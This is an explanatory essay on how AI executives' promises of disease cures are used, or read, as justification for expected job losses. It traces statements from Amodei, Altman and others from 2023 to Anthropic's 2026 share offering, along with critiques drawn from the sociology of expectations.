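# The public case for AI benefits: how promised cures are used to justify job losses

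## What is the argument that future cures justify lost jobs?

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a possible future in an interview with *Behind the Curtain*, a column on the American news site Axios. In that future, he said, "cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year," the government balances its budget, and "20% of people don't have jobs." He also forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

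Many people who speak for the AI industry mention great medical gains and large job losses together. Some go further and make the trade-off argument, which holds that AI's promised benefits, above all cures for major diseases, justify accepting the harm its deployment does to workers. These cures have become central to the public case for AI. Teslo (2026) observed in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* that technology leaders who disagree about AI's dangers have converged on curing cancer as their strongest argument for AI.

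### The companies, the tools and the drugs

The AI developers discussed here are the companies that build the most capable general AI models, chiefly OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). A single general model can draft a contract, write software, answer a customer's complaint or summarise the research on a tumour. A specialised scientific tool does one research job. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Its creators won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, but it cannot do unrelated work such as accounting.

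The largest medical promises concern general-purpose AI systems. *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's 2024 essay on AI's benefits, praises AlphaFold but expects far more from what he calls powerful AI, which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks. He imagines it as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. Software that could do all of a biologist's desk work could presumably do much of other people's desk work too, which is why the promise of cures is tied to the prospect of job losses.

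Labour displacement means the loss of jobs or paid tasks because machines now do the work. It is a wider idea than unemployment. A translator whose agency now sends her only machine drafts to correct has lost paid tasks and still has a job, while a dismissed clerk who finds a new post within a month barely shows in the unemployment figures. Amodei's "20% of people" is presumably an unemployment rate, since Axios gives his forecast as unemployment of 10–20%. (Taken literally, the phrase would describe an unusually busy country. About four in ten American adults have no job at any given time, most of them because they are retired, studying or looking after family.)

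A potential cure must go through a long process before it reaches patients. Drug developers usually start with a target, a molecule in the body, often a protein, that plays some part in the disease. They look for another molecule that acts on the target and test it in cells and animals. If the results are good enough, they test it in people, in three phases of clinical trials. Phase 1 tests safety, usually in a few dozen volunteers. Phase 2 tests for signs of benefit in a larger group of patients. Phase 3 is meant to prove the benefit in large groups, typically by comparing the drug with a placebo or the existing treatment. The company then submits its results to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether the drug may be sold.

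AI may greatly shorten the search for a target or a molecule, but researchers running a phase 3 trial that measures survival still have to wait to see how long the patients live. Amodei accepts that developing a cancer cure may take a minimum amount of time that no increase in intelligence can reduce. So when a company announces that AI has found a promising molecule, most of the development process is still to come.

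### Five premises

Spelled out, the trade-off argument runs like this:

1. AI will bring large medical gains.
2. The gains will come soon.
3. Getting them requires the rapid deployment of general AI systems across the economy.
4. The gains outweigh the harm to workers.
5. The workers who lose will receive compensation, or else they ought to accept the loss.

Therefore society should go ahead with rapid deployment, in spite of the labour displacement.

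Most of the argument's moral force comes from the medical gains. Without them, a defender could still point to economic growth, the next item in Amodei's scenario, but "the economy will be bigger" is much harder to say to someone who has just lost a job than "your child will not die of leukaemia".

The argument depends only partly on when the cures arrive. If slower deployment would delay a cure by one year, the harm is the deaths and illness that the cure would have prevented in that year, which is much the same whether the cure was due in 2035 or in 2060. The argument can therefore still hold if the cures are far off, but its supporters can no longer tell workers that the cures will make up for their lost jobs. If the job losses come within five years and the cures in forty, the people who lose their jobs and the people who benefit are largely different, and a clerk dismissed at 55 is unlikely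 to see any benefit. A distant date also leaves more time for the forecast to go wrong, or for medicine to find the cure by other means.

Rejecting the premise that cures require rapid general deployment probably weakens the argument most, because the cures would then no longer depend on the job losses. A society could have both the cures and the jobs, for example by giving laboratories the best models at once and letting offices adopt them more slowly. Amodei's virtual biologist is a reason to think that curing diseases will take a very capable general system, but not that insurers and law firms must adopt it quickly. To show that, a defender needs a further premise, such as that sales to offices pay for the models used in the science.

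Even if the gains are real, near and impossible to get without the job losses, they might still not justify those losses. Comparing the two requires a common measure for years of life and years without work, and people disagree about what should be counted. Teslo, who has a background in biology and calls curing disease a noble mission, points out that work provides agency, status and belonging as well as income. In her view, a vague promise of cures would not be worth permanently diminishing most people's lives.

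Economists have a compensation test, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, which a change passes if the winners could repay the losers, whether or not they do. Widespread cures might well pass it. But workers who lose their jobs can't pay rent with money they never receive, so a defender has to show either that they will be repaid or that they have a duty to bear the loss for the sake of the sick. Repayment depends on taxes and politics. Amodei floated one scheme to Axios, a "token tax" under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government for redistribution. A duty to bear the loss is a moral claim, which would need a defence even if every medical forecast came true.

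Someone can also believe in the cures but reject the whole bargain because they don't expect lasting job losses, and so see little harm for the cures to justify. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive at the time, took roughly this position, as Fortune (2025) reported. He expected AI to help with "curing terrible diseases" and said that new technology generally creates new jobs that are better than the old ones.

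### Justification, consolation and warning

Speakers may mention a bright future and lost jobs together for several reasons, but critics often treat all such statements as the trade-off argument.

One version of the argument is justification, in which the gain is a reason to accept the loss. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, gave a close to pure example in early 2026. Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, quoted him as looking forward to a glorious future "even if there is temporary job displacement to deal with". The benefit he had in mind was entrepreneurship rather than medicine. He said that people do not enjoy their jobs and could start small businesses instead. Rogelberg (2026), in *Perplexity CEO says AI layoffs aren’t so bad*, and the Miami Herald both took him to mean that the result would be worth the layoffs.

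In summaries of this sort, the judgement that something is "worth it" may be the reporter's. Gizmodo put the heading "AI Will Cause Harm, but It's Worth It" in an article about Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had predicted that AI researchers would help "essentially cure all disease". The heading is Gizmodo's wording and does not mention jobs, although combined with Huang's prediction it resembles the trade-off argument.

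Consolation is a more modest argument, in which the speaker takes the losses as given and points to something good that will arrive alongside them. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, writes of "whole classes of jobs going away" and then turns to a world "getting so much richer so quickly" that it can consider new policies. He claims there only that the wealth will make the losses easier to deal with, not that it justifies them. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, published in Faster, Please!, compared the passage with Amodei's 20% figure and guessed that Altman had in mind new jobs plus some form of universal income.

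Amodei presented his own sentence as a warning. The cure makes the harm more alarming, because a fifth of people may be out of work even if things go well and cancer is cured. He told Axios that companies and government should stop "sugar-coating" what was coming, and that those who make the technology have "a duty and an obligation to be honest". Morris (2025), in *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs*, published the same day, also read the interview as an appeal to the public and lawmakers to prepare. Amodei was still warning in January 2026, when he wrote that it was "deeply unclear" whether existing institutions are mature enough for the power that AI will bring. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) introduced that essay as a sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*.

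The Axios sentence joins two forecasts with "and", which is not enough to make it a justification. For that, Amodei would need to say that the cures are worth the lost jobs, or use them as a reason not to slow deployment. Two statements from different occasions are not enough either. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Amodei told prospective investors that cancer and several other major diseases would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. A critic can fairly combine that promise with his 2025 job forecast to construct the trade-off argument, as long as the critic acknowledges having combined them.

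Another reason for caution is that Amodei does not treat stopping AI as an option. "You can’t just step in front of the train and stop it," he told Axios; in his view, the most anyone can do is steer. People justify choices, and on this view stopping is not one of the choices. Anthropic does choose to build and sell its models, however, and had released a new one the week before the interview. That choice needs defending, but saying that AI is coming anyway is a different defence from saying that it will cure cancer, and evidence for one does little to support the other.

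### CNN's reply

CNN's business newsletter responded on 30 May 2025, mainly objecting that Amodei had cited no research for his claim that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear. It described the claim as typical of the technology industry, which tells the public that "AI will fix everything, but first it has to ruin everything" and expects them to take the reason on trust. It also called Amodei a salesman with an interest in making his product seem inevitable and frighteningly powerful.

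CNN added the words "has to". Amodei had described a cure and mass joblessness occurring together, but CNN's version makes the ruin a necessary step towards the cure. That is the premise about deployment, which he did not assert in that sentence. CNN was right about the missing research. The charge of salesmanship is harder to assess, since an interested party can still make a correct forecast, and proposing a tax on one's own revenue is an unusual way to market a product. Amodei had anticipated the suspicion in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he wrote that AI companies talking about benefits "can come off like propagandists". *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reported that in August 2026 he said the most accurate criticism of the companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises.

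CNN also asked the labour economist Aaron Sojourner whether 10% growth and mass unemployment could occur together. He said they could if labour productivity, the output from each hour of work, jumped by 30%. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If unemployment rises from about 4% to 20%, a sixth of workers lose their jobs, and the rest must each produce about 32% more for total output to grow by 10%. Sojourner called the idea "wildly unprecedented", because productivity grew by only 2% to 3% a year as computers spread in the 1980s and 1990s. His figure is for a change that happens within one year. If the job losses were spread over five years, the longest period in Amodei's forecast, and the economy grew by 10% a year, productivity would have to rise by about 14% a year. That is less extreme, but still about five to seven times the rate of the computer era.

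CNN also quoted the entrepreneur Mark Cuban, who doubted the predicted job losses. He pointed out that America once had more than two million secretaries, and he expected new companies to raise total employment. Such doubt weakens the warning about jobs, and it also leaves less harm for the trade-off argument to justify.

CNN also criticized the promise of a disease-free future as "unfalsifiable". That seems right for the Axios interview, because Amodei put the job losses within five years but gave no date for the cure.

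## Who has made the case, and how has it changed since 2023?

Between 2023 and 2026, the medical promises became firmer, while forecasts about jobs changed direction twice. Amodei set no date for a cancer cure in May 2025, but other executives had already set dates for larger promises, and by late 2026 he had too. Early promoters of AI said it would create more jobs than it destroyed. In 2025 Amodei and Altman both predicted heavy job losses, and in 2026 both softened their warnings as their companies prepared to go public.

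### Cures and more jobs

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in many AI companies, published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023, largely in reply to people who wanted to slow AI down. He listed benefits ranging from new medicines to a patient tutor for every child. On jobs, he argued that the fear of automation rests on the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. When a machine makes a product cheaper, he wrote, customers can spend more on other things, and other firms hire people to make them. AI could therefore bring "record job and wage growth". In October 2023 he went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, arguing that slowing AI would lead to deaths. Andreessen did not use cures to justify job losses, because he expected no overall losses, but people who do expect them can use his claim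 about delay.

Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He had mostly discussed AI's dangers until then, and he also wanted to give people a hopeful future to work towards.

On 21 January 2025, President Donald Trump stood at the White House and announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. Altman said at the event that diseases would "get cured at an unprecedented rate". Larry Ellison, chairman of the software company Oracle, described how a blood test would detect fragments of a tumour, AI would help to read the tumour's genes, and robots would make a personal cancer vaccine in about 48 hours. Trump promised more than 100,000 American jobs almost immediately, and OpenAI cited hundreds of thousands in its announcement. Such figures cover the people who build and run data centres but don't account for office workers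 whose tasks the finished models might take over.

Altman's blog post *Three Observations* appeared less than three weeks later, on 9 February. He wrote that "we can now imagine a world where we cure all diseases", without saying when. He also worried that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up", leaving workers with less bargaining power, but he did not forecast mass unemployment. He suggested that governments might have to step in early, and floated the idea of giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", an allowance of computing power for using AI.

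Demis Hassabis gave the best-known deadline of that spring on 20 April 2025, when the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked him whether AI could end disease. "I think that's within reach," he said. "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not." The answer was heavily hedged, but the deadline is easier to remember than the "maybe". He also said that designing one drug takes about ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks.

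### Losses without cures

Amodei's warning to Axios came five weeks after that broadcast, and Altman published *The Gentle Singularity* within another two weeks. Altman admitted that whole classes of jobs would go, but he promised almost nothing in medicine. He mentioned disease near the beginning, in a list of things people still suffer from, and the benefits he offered were wealth and faster science. He expected systems capable of original insights in 2026. To reassure readers about work, he imagined that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many modern jobs were fake. The people who hold those jobs find them important, and he expected the same of future jobs.

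In his early 2026 remark about "temporary job displacement", Srinivas promised small businesses rather than cures. Paris Marx, who writes the newsletter Disconnect, objected that such remarks exaggerate both the job losses and the benefits. About a decade earlier, forecasters had said that robots and self-driving cars would soon eliminate close to half of all jobs. According to Marx, technology firms used new software in those years mainly to lower pay and weaken workers' bargaining position, while the public debated a wave of unemployment that never came. On this view, the trade-off argument distracts people by having them weigh imaginary cures against imaginary job losses while employers cut what they pay illustrators and writers. Marx's history is a good reason to be wary of forecasts, but the earlier machines failed to do most of the work their promoters had in mind, whereas general AI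 systems in 2026 can already do much of what their promoters expect.

The last two statements in this table come from Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

| Date | Speaker and audience | Promised benefit | Deadline | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June and October 2023 | Marc Andreessen, online essays | New medicines, lives saved | None | Record growth in jobs and wages |
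| October 2024 | Dario Amodei, online essay | Prevention or cure of most diseases | Five to ten years after powerful AI arrives | People stay useful at first; later the economy may need a new design |
| 21 January 2025 | Donald Trump, Sam Altman and Larry Ellison, at the White House | Rapid cures, personal cancer vaccines | None for the cures | More than 100,000 new jobs |
| 9 February 2025 | Altman, blog post | A world that can cure all diseases | None | Labour may lose power to capital |
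| 20 April 2025 | Demis Hassabis, American television | The end of disease | "Maybe within the next decade or so" | None in the exchange about disease |
| 28 May 2025 | Amodei, interview with Axios | A cure for cancer, 10% growth | None | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go in one to five years |
| 10 June 2025 | Altman, blog post | Wealth, faster science | Original insights from AI in 2026 | Whole classes of jobs will go |
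| Early 2026 | Aravind Srinivas, *All-In* podcast | New small businesses | None | "Temporary" displacement |
| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic's seven founders, letter to investors | Potential cures for major diseases | None attached to the claim | Trial reports take minutes instead of months |
| 10 November 2026 | Amodei, video for investors | Four kinds of disease become "relics of the past" | Less than a decade | None in the passage about disease |

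Only the Axios interview pairs a cure with mass unemployment, and Amodei was giving a warning there. The other speakers who promised cures mostly predicted more jobs or didn't discuss jobs, and those who admitted job losses offered something other than cures in return. It is therefore harder to find one executive making the full trade-off argument than its critics suggest, and listeners often have to piece it together from several statements, sometimes by different people.

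Politicians have tended to promise cures while denying that AI will eliminate jobs. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that AI would make workers more productive and never replace human beings. The White House's *AI Action Plan*, published that July, said that breakthroughs in medicine and other fields would raise living standards for all Americans, and that AI would complement people's work. Politicians have an obvious reason to say this, because they need votes from the people whose jobs are at risk.

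OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major funder of Leading the Future, a political fund that backs candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In early November 2026 he predicted significant progress in treating diseases within 12 to 18 months, and said that AI might eventually make death a choice, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). Some people in the industry apparently believe such forecasts. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, has said that AI researchers are taking up smoking because they are so confident of a cure.

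### Softer warnings about work

Amodei's message in early 2026 was much the same as in late 2025. At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, he said that AI "will help us cure cancer" and immediately turned to its "immense and grave risks". In an essay published the same month, he repeated his forecast that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs, as Axios noted. He also named AI companies themselves as a danger, which he admitted was "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one.

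By May, Amodei's emphasis had changed. Fortune (2026) reported that he drew on the Jevons paradox while speaking to reporters in Manhattan alongside Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons had noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found many new uses for the cheaper power. Amodei applied the idea to office work, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", and each person produces ten times as much.

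The arithmetic holds for one worker, but an employer will keep the whole staff only if customers want roughly ten times the output. If demand only triples, three workers in ten can meet it. Amodei himself cautioned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies did. Fortune inferred that new work might come too late for people who lose their jobs.

Altman changed his message in a similar way, and Ma pointed out that both men's companies were heading for share offerings. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the offerings prompted the change. Amodei credited the argument to two economists, Alex Imas and Torsten Slok, and he may have been persuaded by it. Investors also might not have minded the older forecast, since a company that can do the work of half the junior staff in every office has a lot to sell, though voters and regulators had more reason to dislike it.

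### The August concession

In a post on X on 15 August 2026, Amodei disagreed with critics who blamed his warnings for the public's low opinion of AI, some of whom had urged Anthropic to run a cheerful advertising campaign. He wrote that ordinary people have distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry for decades, that they suspect them of "cooking up some new way to screw them over", and that advertising would not change this. In the central passage, which the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog, Amodei wrote that "saying that AI will cure cancer is more a cliche than it is inspiring" (Willison 2026). He added that most people think the claim is deceptive, and that the remedy was "actually curing cancer".

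He then made the admission about undelivered promises. He hoped that Anthropic's work in biology and medicine would produce "some early glimmers" within months and incredible results within years. According to Ma, he vowed to avoid empty promises and be honest about the risks until real achievements arrived.

Unusually for the head of an AI developer, he had come close to refusing to use the industry's favourite argument. His reason was that it no longer worked, and he did not say that it was false. The word "deceptive" described what most people think, and he had little evidence for that. Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, cited the post alongside Pew Research Center figures showing that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned.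 Those figures show that people are worried about AI, but worried people can still believe that it will cure cancer.

An OpenAI employee replied that a cure might not restore trust either. She pointed out that the pharmaceutical industry regularly produces medical advances and remains one of the least trusted industries. She thought people would also judge AI companies on their prices, their lobbying, who can use their products, how they share the gains and who ends up with the power. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a long-standing critic of Anthropic's warnings, argued for making AI widely available.

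Her reply matters for the trade-off argument because Amodei, in his passage about trust, treats the missing cures as the main grievance. A bookkeeper who fears for her job may fully believe the promises about cancer and still object to how the industry plans to fulfill them.

Less than six weeks later, Mion (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* on 23 September that Amodei again expected AI to help cure most diseases, within five to ten years. This time he could cite a result, as Anthropic's Claude had found a molecular system that might offer a new way to edit genes. It was the kind of early sign he had hoped for in August, though a possible editing mechanism is still far from a treatment.

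### The November share offering

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, is the document a company must file before it sells shares to the American public. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may not consider profit alone. According to the filing, they must balance shareholders' financial interests, the company's stated purpose of developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and the interests of "those materially affected by our conduct". Workers whom Claude displaces would seem to belong to that last group. But the directors need only weigh these workers' interests, and under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue if the directors fail to do so.

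The founders' letter first appeared with this filing. In it, the seven co-founders wrote that AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach". They expected it to speed up biology and medicine greatly, "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia", and named cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. "Could", "potentially" and "within reach" each weaken the claim, and the founders gave no date. They may have been careful for legal reasons, because the American law that protects many corporate forecasts from shareholders' lawsuits does not cover initial public offerings.

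In one of the letter's medical examples, the same automation brings both a gain to medicine and a loss of paid tasks, on a small scale. The founders wrote that Anthropic's technology can cut the time needed to write clinical trial reports "from months to minutes", as Constantin reported. Patients could benefit if the reports reach regulators sooner. But drug companies employ medical writers to produce these reports, and a tool that finishes them in minutes takes over much of their work.

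Amodei made a much bolder claim in a video of about 42 minutes, with which Anthropic began marketing its shares on 10 November. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026) transcribes the start of the sentence a little differently from the news reports, but every version includes the same deadline and "I think". Amodei added that AI could bring "an age of miracles" if "we do this right". Doctors and Germany's former health minister, Karl Lauterbach, replied that the deadline was impossible.

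"Relics of the past" can mean several things. Smallpox is a relic because nobody catches it any more, whereas leprosy might count as one in rich countries because doctors can cure it and few people there get it. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) used a still weaker sense, that the four diseases would no longer be major unsolved problems for medicine. It also pointed out that the 2024 essay had set different goals for the four and had counted the years from the arrival of powerful AI. The video counted from the present, so its ten years run from November 2026 to November 2036. To meet that date, powerful AI would need to exist already on the essay's slower schedule of ten years, but could arrive as late as 2031 on the faster schedule of five.

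Reece called the promise the most compelling justification for Anthropic's approach that he had seen, but doubted it would win trust after so much "doom and gloom". TechSpot described it as heavily mocked and quoted the biotech executive Rami Elghandour, who thought it sounded desperate in a sales pitch. Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* reported that technology leaders besides Amodei also believed AI could help eliminate such diseases within a decade, while pharmaceutical executives remained sceptical.

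Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing included little about the risks to everyone else, and proposed a second prospectus, addressed to the public. Companies issue a prospectus so that investors know what could go wrong before they put in their money. Workers who may lose their jobs have a similar interest in knowing the risks, but no company has to send them a document before it releases a model.

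### Do the two statements conflict?

In August Amodei said that the promise of curing cancer fails to persuade the public, and in November he said that cancer will soon be a relic. These statements don't literally contradict each other, because a person can believe a forecast and also think it makes poor advertising. The audiences also differed. People buying shares in a company want to know what its chief executive expects, and it would have been odd to leave out a benefit that he considers among the most important.

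He also kept to part of what he had said in August. In the video, he linked public trust to safety, saying that the company that "gets the risks right" would earn the "license to operate". He did not ask viewers to trust Anthropic because of the cures.

Amodei's vow about empty promises is harder to reconcile with what he said later. By November Anthropic had cured no disease, yet in a video made to sell shares he was repeating the claim he had called a cliché, adding a deadline and three more kinds of illness. In August he had set an actual cure as the standard, and the video did not meet it. He could answer that the promise was not empty, because he believed it and had some early results. But listeners cannot check his beliefs, and the discovery announced in September is little help in predicting when heart disease will end.

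The contrast with the founders' letter is even sharper because Amodei signed the letter and spoke in the video within about two weeks. If AI produced several good cancer drugs but no general cure in a decade, the letter would still be accurate, but the video's forecast would be wrong. Buyers of the shares had access to both versions, while most of the public saw only the short clip that included the deadline.

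Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and McQue (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* that critics thought its commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success would now be tested. The medical part of that commitment will be hard to check. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) noted that public benefit is much harder to measure than profit, especially for AI companies whose leaders promise everything from cancer cures to prosperity. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in the same article that the real test would come if the public benefit became costly. In the video, Amodei does at least give a date, which answers CNN's complaint about the Axios interview in 2025. By late 2036, anyone will be able to compare deaths from cancer and heart disease with what he told investors.

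## Why do promised cures persuade before they exist?

A promised cure can change what people do long before anyone knows whether it will work. Investors fund a company, graduates choose one laboratory over another, and a legislator postpones a strict rule. Researchers who study these effects call their subject the sociology of expectations. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, proposed studying the effects a forecast has today, leaving aside whether it will come true. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, argued that expectations steer research and attract interest and investment. Scholars in the field call expectations "performative" because stating one can help bring it about.

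*Promises, promises, promises* (Nerlich, 2017) distinguishes two meanings of "promise". A person who promises to feed the cat takes on an obligation, whereas a promising technology merely looks likely to do well. When an executive says that AI will cure cancer, listeners may hear a commitment, but nobody owes them anything if it doesn't.

### How a promise turns into a budget

Promoters start by connecting a new technology to a problem that nearly everyone wants solved. Joly and Le Renard (2021) argue in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises* that promoters must make the promise both legitimate and credible, and that these aims conflict. The technology seems necessary because it is radically new and older methods have failed, but people judge credibility by experience, and they have none with a radically new technology. AI developers can get round this by citing specialised scientific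 tools with a track record, such as AlphaFold in biology, when they promise cures from general AI systems. The linguist Emily Bender has complained about this habit of using narrow successes to justify building "everything machines".

Investors back the promise of cures for profit, biologists for computing time, and ministers for a national industry. A shared picture of the future lets them plan around one another. Beckert (2021) describes how organisations use such imagined futures to justify decisions and coordinate their work when nobody can calculate what will happen. The Stargate announcement offered something to all three groups by presenting rapid cures alongside a $500 billion building plan.

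The central claim of *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) is that once a promise attracts money, people start to treat it as a requirement. A funder who has paid for a cancer programme expects results, so the laboratory sets narrower targets and assigns staff to meet them. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes repeated cycles in which a vague picture of a better world leads to specific tasks, with funding and a protected space in which to do them. Governments can add to that protection by holding back regulation. Each cycle may narrow the gap between the promise and what engineers can do, but it doesn't always.

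People sometimes make a promise come true by acting on it, as happened in French farming. Joly and Le Renard describe how plant breeders, farmers' leaders and civil servants presented hybrid maize as the way to modernise the countryside after the Second World War. The government planned to raise yields by a third between 1948 and 1952. The Marshall Plan paid for American seed, a new growers' association organised French seed production, and the national agricultural research institute bred varieties suited to French conditions, which gradually replaced the American ones. Probably nobody would have paid for the breeding if nobody had believed in hybrids.

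Belief can also grow without much progress. When a share price rises, more people invest, and their money pushes the price up further without bringing the cure any closer. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars founded in 2002, observes that early hype often far exceeds what a field eventually delivers. Borup and Konrad compare such episodes to bubbles, but add that expectations sometimes recover after one bursts. In 2003 Brown and Michael studied transplanting animal organs into people, where hopes had already risen and fallen. An observer at the time would have had trouble telling whether the field had reached a dead end or was only facing a long delay. Surgeons first put a gene-edited pig's kidney into a living patient in 2024.

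Promised cures are harder to argue against than most other promises. Someone who doubts a cure risks sounding indifferent to the patients, and can't prove that it will never come. Brown and Michael cite Michael Mulkay's study of British parliamentary debates about embryo research, in which hopeful accounts of the future proved almost impossible to attack.

### The missing deadline

A promise normally loses force when its date passes. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that promises about artificial general intelligence (AGI) largely avoid this. AGI usually means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can do, though researchers disagree about the definition. Belsunces Gonçalves defines deep hype as long-term overpromising about the transformation of civilisation, which hardly anyone can check now because it rests on so many uncertainties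 and extends so far into an undefined future. Investors hurry during ordinary hype because they believe an opportunity is about to close, but during deep hype they feel the same urgency even though the opportunity stays open for decades.

Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine uncertainties about AGI. Four concern the technology: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Doubt about one point can make a claim about another hard to disprove. If no cure has come by 2035, a promoter can say that the systems of 2035 were not yet AGI, and without an agreed definition nobody can show otherwise. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly adopted a definition under which AGI will have arrived when it generates $100 billion in profits. That definition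 can be checked, but a company could meet it without curing anyone.

Meanwhile, investors are already putting money into AI. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, which Belsunces Gonçalves calls the largest funding round ever for a private technology start-up.

The theory fits undated promises better than dated ones. Amodei's "less than a decade" can publicly turn out wrong, and so can the 2011 forecast by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, which gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028. The paper is also theoretical and relies on selected statements by prominent people. It includes no count of how many promises lacked dates and no comparison with another industry. It also places the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training after a Senate hearing, but the letter came eight weeks before the hearing. Its assumption that AGI is not technically feasible was disputed in 2025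 and looks much weaker at the end of 2026.

### What the senators heard

That hearing, in May 2023, was the first of six on AI oversight that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed all six, which contained about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach classified the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages of one to six lines into themes. Three beliefs recurred: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values.

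The study's strongest evidence shows how a claim can lose its qualifications as others repeat it. At the first hearing, Altman said that OpenAI was working on tools that might one day help with problems such as climate change and cancer, but added that current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, included curing cancer among "enormously productive uses", without Altman's caveat.

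Leach concludes that belief in such benefits makes whatever harm AI may do seem "ultimately worth it". This comes close to the trade-off argument, but it is Leach's account of how the testimony affects people. None of the witnesses or senators quoted in the study says that the benefits outweigh every harm. Just before he mentioned cancer, Blumenthal also said of the benefits that "we haven't really talked about them much", which suggests that they did not dominate the hearings.

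The study's figures for industry influence are inconsistent. Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry and gives the share as ten of sixteen, but the paper's appendix lists 21 people. Eight of them (38%) are labeled only as technology industry. Three more have both an industry label and an academic or research one, and another two used to work in the industry, for a total of 13 (62%). But a witness's employment history doesn't reliably show what the witness said, since the 13 include Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and Margaret Mitchell, all critics of the big AI companies, and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and testified about his worries.

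Leach set out to find how the industry frames the public interest, and does not report using a second coder or how often each theme appeared. Another reader might have identified danger as a main theme, since one hearing was about election deepfakes and former insiders testified at another.

Even a more rigorous reading of the transcripts could not show that companies promised cures to avoid regulation, because transcripts record only what people said and how others responded. Evidence of intent usually comes from private documents, such as the 1969 tobacco company memo containing the line "Doubt is our product". Leach cites nothing comparable from an AI company, and some public evidence suggests the opposite. At the first hearing, Altman asked for an agency to license the most powerful models, though licences might also have kept out smaller rivals, so his motives remain unclear. That September,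 Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing plan, which Congress did not pass before its term ended. Hopes of a cure may have weakened support for the plan, but they did not stop Blumenthal from proposing strict rules.

### Three earlier promises

American campaigners were promising a cure for cancer long before there were AI companies. In December 1969 a citizens' committee bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Richard Nixon that he could cure cancer and suggesting he do it by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. In January 1971 Nixon compared the task to splitting the atom and landing on the moon. That December he signed the National Cancer Act, which authorised about $1.6 billion over three years and began what became known as the War on Cancer.

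There was no general cure by 1976, and the age-adjusted cancer death rate kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third. Around 70% of American patients now survive at least five years, compared with 49% in the mid-1970s, although part of the improvement comes from finding tumours earlier. The most common childhood leukaemia was once nearly always fatal, but most children with it now recover.

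Taxpayers paid for the research, but much of the fall in cancer deaths came from people smoking less, which needed no laboratory cure. In 1986 John Bailar and Elaine Smith argued in *Progress against Cancer?* that decades of effort devoted mainly to treatment had been a "qualified failure", and that more money should go to prevention. If they were right, some people developed cancers that a different programme would have prevented.

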